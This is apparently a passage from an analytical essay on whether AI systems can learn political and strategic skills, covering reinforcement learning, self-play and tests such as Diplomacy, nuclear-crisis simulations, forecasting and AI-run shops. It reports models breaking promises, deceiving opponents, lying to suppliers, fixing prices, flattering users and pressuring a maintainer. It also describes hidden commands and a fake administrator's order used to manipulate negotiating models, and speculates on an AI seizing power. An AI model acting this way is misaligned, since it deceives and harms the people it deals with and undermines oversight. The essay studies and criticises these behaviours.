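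Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The expert in their model knew which one and usually played it. A copier that took its own choices as evidence of which machine was best tended to repeat them, and it settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs the paper shows. A copier that learned only from the payouts found the best machine in all three. Three runs can only illustrate the bias, but the argument behind them is general, and the bias remains no matter how much data the copier has or how well it predicts.

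The problem is small if the model has information that reveals the hidden reason. A model trained to copy a party leader can postpone a vote for the same reason the leader would if it reads the whips' messages before deciding.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A model that imitates a party leader but postpones votes at random has copied her delays without the vote counts they depend on. If the records also show her whips calling members before each decision, the model could learn to call them too, and use its own count to decide whether to postpone.

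*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can learn to experiment from records of an expert's experiments. In one test, five variables affected one another in a pattern that changed every time. The expert altered each variable to see which others moved, then used what it had found to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The system learned to copy the expert from records in which variable D never affected variable E. The researchers then gave it new patterns in which D was an important influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the connection and earned nearly the maximum reward.

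A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The system experimented on those five even when it had never seen the expert work with that combination.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could find out which property of an object earned a reward: its colour, shape or texture. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could still test for the third and use the result, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

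Political writing describes many experiments of this kind and explains the reasons for them. For example, a minister might let a friendly newspaper report that he is considering a tax, wait to see who objects, and explain years later in his memoirs why he did it. So a model's lack of practice during training matters less if the model can try things out once it is deployed.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were much simpler than politics. The tests had a few variables, no feedback loops and a short list of possible actions. The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect a system that has also practised to be more reliable.

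Experimenting on the variables also did not change how they behaved, whereas a whip who rings a member to ask how he will vote shows him that his vote matters, and he may ask for something in return. Some questions also can't be tried out first. A prime minister can't hold a small confidence vote to find out whether she would survive a real one.

### Acting, scoring and adjusting

Reinforcement learning lets a system practise before it has the job. For a negotiator, one round of training might go as follows.

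1. The system sends a message, such as an offer.
2. The other side responds, and the talks continue until they end in a deal or fail.
3. A person or a program gives the result a score.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that choices which scored better than expected become more likely.

Suppose the system at first opens half its negotiations with a demand and half with a question. The probability of a question is *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*θ*)), where *θ* is adjustable and starts at 0. After a negotiation that opens with a question, a simple training rule adds (score − expected score) × (1 − *p*) to *θ*. If the talks succeed with a score of 1 when the expected score was 0.5, *θ* rises to 0.25 and *p* to about 56%.

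The rule makes the same adjustment if the talks succeeded for some other reason, perhaps because the other side was in a hurry. Only repetition averages out such chance effects. The table shows roughly how many attempts it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two approaches at the usual level of statistical significance.

| Success rates of the two approaches | Attempts needed with each |
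|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |

Chance limits a training procedure in much the same way as it limits a significance test. A whip who deals with 100 doubtful promises a year would need about 31 years to confirm the five-point difference in the last row. If politicians have advantages that small, they can hardly have learned them from their own results alone. They may have learned them from richer feedback, such as a member's facial expression, or from each other.

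The source of the score matters as well. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton distinguish human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to, from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences. They prefer grounded rewards, because a system trained on prejudgement can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. If the action is sending a message to a wavering member, an expert's opinion of the message is prejudgement, while a reward based on whether the member turns up to vote is grounded.

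Most training on social tasks so far has used scores of the first kind, usually from another language model. In the simulated environment Sotopia, two characters with private goals talk to each other, and a judge rates how well each did. Ruiyi Wang and colleagues used it in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) to train a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. By GPT-4's ratings, the small model became about as good as GPT-4 at achieving its goals. Human raters scored it lower, which suggests it had partly learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly. The researchers concluded that model judges overestimate systems trained in this way.

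A single score at the end of a conversation also doesn't show which remark made the difference. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), Haofei Yu and colleagues instead rated each remark separately on several scales, and reported better results than earlier methods. In a 2025 study of a game modelled on *Among Us*, in which players must identify an impostor, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues rewarded a model's messages for moving other players' beliefs towards the truth. The model's team won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. To calculate that reward, someone must know who the impostor is, as a game's designer always does. Nobody can score a whip's calls during a leadership plot that way until the plot is over, and it may not be possible even then.

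### Practice partners

A system that needs thousands of attempts to learn can practise against copies of itself, a method called self-play. AlphaZero learned chess this way, and Silver and Sutton list poker, Stratego and StarCraft II among the games in which reinforcement learning systems have equalled or beaten people. Self-play can also improve skills outside the game. Bo Liu and colleagues reported in *SPIRAL* (2025) that a small language model got better at mathematics and general reasoning by playing a simple form of poker against itself, and that it improved more than a model that had copied 25,000 expert games.

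In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, and self-play can move towards it. Negotiation has no such strategy, because both sides can gain from a deal and the best offer depends on what the other person expects. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a cooperative game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Systems trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, who didn't play the way the copies did. Those trained with a model of human play did better with people.

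In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained systems to bargain over books, hats and balls. If both sides kept learning, their messages stopped resembling English, so the researchers let only one side learn. It learned bargaining tactics such as claiming to want a worthless item so it could "concede" it later. It also held out for better terms than a system trained only to imitate people. Its practice partners usually gave in, but people more often walked away without a deal.

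Today's language models can play much more realistic people. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. That is impressive, but answering a survey is undemanding, and the result doesn't show how the same person would behave when a party leader was threatening their career.

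Even small inaccuracies matter, because training searches for whatever works best on the simulated people. Suppose a system tries 1,000 approaches that would each succeed with real members 50% of the time, and the simulated success rate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 will then seem to succeed about 82% of the time, and the system will choose it, although it is no better than the rest. The overestimate grows as the system tries more approaches. Testing the top-scoring approaches on real people would expose the error, but that again uses up real attempts.

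Sutton himself is sceptical of simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating what it has learned. They have an interest in this conclusion because they have founded a company to build such systems.

Political opponents also adapt to the system. Pretending to want something worthless works until members tell each other about it. After that, the system's training data describe how members behaved before they knew its tactics. An opponent in self-play adapts too, but only in ways that a copy of the system would produce.

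### Learning on the job

Silver and Sutton think these limits will matter less once systems learn from real experience. They describe an agent whose experience is one continuous "stream" lasting months or years, instead of starting again with each conversation, and which adjusts to the results of its actions. It would also learn a model of how the world responds to what it does. A political adviser of this kind might predict how a member will react to a call, compare the prediction with his actual reaction, and correct itself.

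"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a system that never tests its ideas against the real world will inherit the mistakes of the people it learned from. A system trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. A political model might likewise inherit the popular belief that scholars make bad leaders, and keep it until it had seen enough ordinary leaders succeed and fail.

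"Welcome to the Era of Experience" takes its best evidence from mathematics. The program AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to determine which ones were valid. The paper's other examples are weaker. It suggests that an agent trying to reduce global warming might use measurements of carbon dioxide as its reward, but no measurement could separate one agent's effect from everyone else's. A leader who wants to know whether a war made her country safer has the same difficulty.

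The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks current models most conspicuously lack the ability to learn on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argues that human workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He compares the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a longer set of notes. He put even odds on a system being able, by 2032, to learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

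The example of the saxophone overstates the difficulty for politics, because playing an instrument is a bodily skill, whereas much of what a whip learns about members can be written down. Patel's experience with the coding tool Claude Code is more relevant. After compressing a long session into a summary, the tool often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Ortega and colleagues' copier had the same problem with records made by somebody else. A system doing political work that kept notes on its decisions would need to record its reason for postponing a vote as well as the postponement.

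One commenter replying to the essay argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, as in reinforcement learning. He or she thought current systems are worse than people at judging whether they have succeeded and need more examples, but that both differences are matters of degree. Another commenter gave even odds for the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

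People in the industry also disagree. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about how serious the problem is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In a later piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning fairly soon, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

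If models do learn on the job, they will have an advantage that no politician has, because, as Patel points out, copies of a system could pool what they learn. One whip needs 31 years to collect the attempts in the last row of the table above. A system that worked for whips in 50 parliaments, each with 100 doubtful promises a year, would collect them in less than eight months. Some of what it learned in one parliament would be wrong in another, and few parties would want an adviser that gave their rivals lessons learned from their private calls. But the number of attempts would no longer be the main obstacle to learning skills that politicians use every week.

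According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, companies currently throw away such data and are betting that practice on millions of tasks with checkable answers will also make models good at open-ended work.

Learning from real people also has its own risks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days, and it later said that the ratings had probably contributed. The ratings measured whether users liked an answer, which can differ from whether it helped them. An AI political adviser trained to satisfy a leader might similarly learn to tell her that she has the votes when she doesn't.

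### A committee and a coup

A committee negotiating the wording of a bill is close to the best case for learning by practice. It has perhaps a dozen members, whose past positions are on record. They either agree within weeks or fail to, and the final text shows roughly who got what. A developer could simulate thousands of such negotiations with different members and bills, then check the results against the many real ones that legislatures hold. Most mistakes can also be repaired, so *u* is small. Human judgment also improves with experience in these conditions, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein gave.

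A seizure of power is close to the worst case for learning to act. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. These cases are useful for passive learning, though they are few and varied. But plotters who fail seldom get another attempt, so one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

Simulating a coup would also be very hard. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each one tries to guess what the others will do. The simulation would have to reproduce those guesses accurately, and officers have strong reasons to hide them until the coup begins.

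But people can't practise coups either. The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They had spent decades running the state but had never tried to take it over. The man they named acting president appeared at a press conference with shaking hands, and the attempt collapsed within three days. A system's lack of practice would therefore be less of a disadvantage in a coup than one might expect, since its human rivals would be beginners too.

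They would still be better prepared for parts of it, because they had spent years giving orders and winning over colleagues. A system could practise some of those parts, such as persuading one person at a time. But it would have to choose the day, and judge whether enough people would go along, without having done either before.

But a system could gain a great deal of influence without a coup by getting slightly better terms than its rivals in several thousand committee negotiations, and it could practise for each negotiation.

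## How language models perform in social and strategic tests

Researchers have tried to measure language models' social and strategic skill by having them answer written questions, play board games, respond to simulated crises, forecast real events and run small businesses. The models do very well when someone describes the whole situation to them, but are less reliable when other players can talk, lie and react.

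### Written questions about people

The easiest tests to run are those psychologists already give to people. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on an established situational judgment test. Claude, Copilot and you.com's smart assistant were significantly better than the people at proposing suitable behaviour, and their ratings of the options agreed well with experts' ratings. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

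*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* reports a similar result from 2025 for six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. On five tests of emotional intelligence, the models averaged 81% correct and people averaged 56%. In one question, the test-taker has to pick the most likely reason Alex suddenly feels afraid while walking home from work. The right answer is footsteps in a dark alley, and the wrong ones are forgotten office keys, laughter, and a barking dog behind a fence.

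The models may have seen some of these questions in training, since psychologists have used the tests for years. But the researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions, and 467 participants judged them to be as clear and realistic as the originals. Writing good new questions takes more than recall, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Both studies measure judgment about a situation that somebody has already described, not timing, relationships or the use of current information. Whoever wrote the question about Alex had already noticed what needed explaining. Nobody told the party leader that one of her five promises was suspect, or gave her four possible explanations to choose from. The researchers who ran the emotional intelligence tests similarly say that real conversations are messier than their short, well-structured scenarios.

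Scores on a situational judgment test predicted Army officers' leadership ratings only weakly, and they may predict even less for a model. A person who does well on a social test has probably also learned to keep a secret and to stop talking at the right moment, but we can't assume that a model with the same score has learned either.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy adds opponents. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. They negotiate in private before each move, then all reveal their orders at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. Allies matter because an attack often fails without support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. The game tests how well players predict what others will do, time attacks and betrayals, and manage relationships, though these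 last only a single game.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A language model wrote its messages, but a separate planning system chose its moves. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and reported in 2024 that it consistently outplayed them but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. So Cicero seems to have won mostly through tactics, the part of the game least like a party leader's phone calls.

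Meta's other program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without talking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on expert players' impressions, Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced people avoid. It often abandoned areas that people would think vital to defend, and pushed into areas that were easier to hold. It had learned by playing against itself as well as from human games, so its originality doesn't show what a system could learn from records alone.

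*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Each model in the comparison played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. A player who survives until the game stops in 1925 scores 25 points plus one for each supply centre, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, and Gemma 3, a small Google model, averaged 29.4. France starts with three centres, and Gemma 3's average is about the score for surviving with four or five.

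These opponents were weak, so the scores don't show how o3 would do against people. The effect of instructions is more informative. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the basic instructions, and 9 of 10 when it was urged to attack and told that staying put never wins. So at least some of what it lacked was easy to put into words.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find the promises that each of four models made in eight games and check whether the model's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

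Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would restrict them strategically and broke the most restrictive ones. But the models often wrote the orders for supporting another unit incorrectly, and the count of broken promises included those a model failed to act on. Some of the apparent betrayals may therefore have been badly written orders rather than deliberate strategy.

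### When talking made a model worse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, had models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. The table gives results for games with four players.

| Model | Supply centres without talking | With talking | Attacks that succeeded without talking | With talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 69% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 47% |
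| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 23% | 20% |

The two strongest planners, o1 and o1-preview, ended with fewer centres when they could negotiate. Yao and colleagues think that so much social interaction disrupted the models' planning. But in their data, o1's attacks succeeded almost twice as often with negotiation, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

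Perhaps o1 was too agreeable. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, more than for any other model in the table, and it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one. A player who has promised peace to all its neighbours can't expand without breaking a promise. Duffy and colleagues suspected the same of o3. When players couldn't talk, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on their scale, but when they could, the difference fell to 0.65, which could easily be chance. Talking also lets weaker players combine against the strongest one, which would hold back a good planner however well it negotiated. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

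Yao and colleagues also tested cooperation with the card game Hanabi, in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints. Like a party whip, a good player has to work out what a colleague knows from a very small clue. A perfect score is 25. The best model overall, o1, averaged 16.4 with two players and 14.2 with five. Most of the 54,977 human games that the researchers collected from a hobby website scored between 15 and 25, and no model reached the 25th percentile of those games. People who post their scores online are probably better than the average player.

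*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares what models and people write in the same position. Three models wrote the next message at 1,000 moments from online Diplomacy games between people. A fourth model then checked every message for eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and discussing specific moves. All three models differed most persistently from people in how they expressed personal thoughts and reassured the other player. Training them on 18,420 messages by people who were gaining ground narrowed most of the differences, but these two remained.

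In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more centres, though the correlations were small, from .13 to .24. They were smallest for personal thoughts and reassurance, so the models' differences from people might not lose them many centres. Li and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the models play whole games. The models were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may write more like people.

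### Hidden roles and bargaining

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who try to avoid suspicion while everyone votes on whom to eliminate. The game tests lying, detecting lies and choosing when to accuse someone. The French company Foaster ran 210 games between seven models in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won about 97% of its games. This result shows a large gap between models, but no people took part. Each game also lasts only a few rounds, so players have to keep their lies consistent for minutes rather than years.

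Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger bargaining contest. Contestants from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Negotiators with warm instructions did better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Much of this fits research on human negotiators. Some contestants also won concessions by hiding commands to the other side's model in their messages, which would not work on a person.

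In the game Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues had a model try to win over players that regarded it as an enemy, all of them copies of one small model. Lies worked 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time. A system that learned to negotiate against models like these might learn mostly how to exploit weaknesses that people don't have.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that larger models often bargain better, and that most studies test models without any training in negotiation. Both points suggest that published results underestimate what a developer could achieve today. But bargaining tests also leave out a lot. *TradeWar* (2026), for example, describes its simulation of trade talks between countries as a stylised setting that isn't meant to predict real policy.

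### Simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed recent evidence about timing comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and occasionally an accident made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen.

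Whether a scenario had a deadline greatly affected the results. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and usually did what it had announced, which its opponents exploited. When there was a deadline, it held back until near the end and then escalated sharply. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

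A change like this is expected when players make repeated promises, because the future counts for less as the last turn approaches. GPT-5.2's late escalation may therefore show a grasp of timing. But this is the easiest kind, because both sides knew from the scenario when the game would end, whereas the party leader has to guess when her colleagues will run out of patience.

There were also very few games. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a swing as large as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

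Payne reports that the models deceived each other spontaneously. Claude matched its words to its actions 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but regularly went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. This looks like building trust in order to exploit it. However, every model had to give a public signal and choose a private action that did not have to match it, which is a fairly strong hint that deception was an option. One of Payne's most dramatic examples is also weaker evidence of deception than it appears. GPT-5.2 announced a limited nuclear campaign and chose one, but the game's accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

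The models were fairly good at predicting one another. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. But before one defeat, Gemini made a mistake that people often make too. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a threat.

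None of the three models made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. All three also used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. A human leader who could not concede anything would not stay in power long, and the leader with five undecided members will probably have to give at least one of them something. The game may have encouraged the models' behavior, since it always produced a winner and gave them no voters, generals or family to think about.

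Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's own, milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario.

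Wording and instructions seem to affect the results of these tests a lot. In a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight copies of a model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, and all five models tested escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used the same design and reported much less escalation after two simple changes that required no retraining. Payne's games were all in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether the associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. If a few sentences or a change of language can make an aggressive model peaceful, these tests measure the effect of the instructions as well as the model's judgment.

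### Forecasting

Over the past year, models have improved most clearly at forecasting. Forecasting tests how well they judge probabilities and use current information, and the answers are not in any training data because the events haven't happened yet.

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still better than any AI system, but current trends would put AI ahead of them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records.

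On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of several hundred.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the win, because an AI system had already come third in the spring cup. A single win could be luck. If 50 entrants, 10 of them AI systems, were all equally skilled, an AI system would win 20% of the time, and AI systems would take both of the top two places about 4% of the time.

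The winners are specialised systems built on ordinary language models. Some combine models from several companies and have them argue about the answer, and others buy data that ordinary models can't access. A simpler system that Metaculus runs came 33rd in the spring cup, which had 1,130 human entrants. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that only 54 forecasters had answered most of the questions, so the system was slightly below the middle of the serious field.

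Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) connects these results to tacit knowledge. Its author, an experienced forecaster, thinks models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this sense matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when proper research would take too long. A model can do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic; for another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He works with Preseen, the AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring cup, so he has an incentive to rate such systems highly.

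If he is right, some apparent talent for judgment is a way of coping with too little time. This would apply to parts of politics where the relevant facts are public, but not to judging the promise that came too fast.

Unlike politicians, developers can also repeat the same test. They can give a system only the information available on some past date, see what it predicts, then change its instructions and ask the same question again. This works because the forecast had no effect on the event, whereas the leader's decision about her vote helped cause the result.

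A politician also needs to compare what will happen if she delays a vote until Tuesday with what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters. Even a good answer to such a question may not show what a decision would cause, because leaders usually postpone votes for a reason, and that reason may also affect the outcome.

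Most tournaments also mix politics with science, business and sport. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from the Metaculus community and three AI systems alongside expert forecasts for six main events. Once the outcomes are known, they will allow a more direct comparison between AI systems and political experts, although six events are too few to settle much.

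These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting, but parity with the best people is not enough to refute it.

### Customers who cheat

The tests so far have rules that everyone follows. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. The work tested the model's judgment and how it handled relationships with people who would be back the next day.

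The shop lost money. The model could explain what a shopkeeper should do, but it gave in to polite requests. Staff talked it into offering discount codes, then into giving some goods away, and also got it to stock metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, it agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

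Newer models with better tools mostly made a profit in a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar machine in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded it to give away its whole stock. When the developers added a second model as its boss, the journalists forged a document from the company's board removing the boss's authority. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists enjoyed cheating the machine more than buying from it, a motive that is unusual among retail customers but fairly common in politics.

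Models behave much more ruthlessly in a simulated version of the same business. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It lied to suppliers to get lower prices, promised a customer a refund but never sent it, and agreed on prices with its competitors. But the customers, suppliers and competitors were simulated too, and were probably easier to fool than a newsroom, whereas real suppliers would eventually tell each other what the model had told them.

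Language models have also become more persuasive in conditions closer to real life. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet swayed quiz-takers more often than human persuaders did, even though the humans could earn bonuses. This was true even when the model steered people towards wrong answers that cost them money. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had pressured the maintainer of a software project, who refused.

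### Long campaigns among people who know one another

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers for tests of AI in foreign policy and found 12. Five dealt with real statecraft, and the other seven used substitutes such as the games Diplomacy and Civilization. The search may have missed some tests because it covered only published work, and mostly only abstracts. Governments may also have tests that they keep secret.

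Pozniak and Sania point out that simulations rarely check whether an agreement lasts. Most also ignore how the parties reached it, including the order of their concessions, what they did when talks stalled and how they came to trust each other. A negotiator who wins a slightly better price but antagonizes the other side would do well in most of these tests. The best data would come from real diplomacy, but those are the records states are least willing to release.

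The largest gap in these tests is that none covers a long campaign among people who know one another. Payne's longest games lasted 40 turns. In Diplomacy, every player begins without friends or grudges and forgets the game afterwards. The offended member, by contrast, may have disliked the leader since she took a committee seat from him eight years ago, and he may have told only two friends about it. She also has to keep his support after this vote, while competing with some of the colleagues who are helping her win it. The office shops come closest, because staff saw each other every day and swapped tricks, but nobody's career depended on what happened.

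In tests, researchers also give the system a task and tell it when to act. None of the tests described here measures whether a model would notice, unprompted, that a colleague had gone quiet or that it was the right month to challenge for the leadership. They don't show whether people would keep a bargain with a system after dealing with it for several months, or after its opponents had spent those months studying its habits.

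Long campaigns are hard to test, partly because each one gives only one result. To detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, a researcher would need about 90 campaigns with an AI adviser and 90 without. If each campaign took a year, developers would have replaced the model several times before the results came in.
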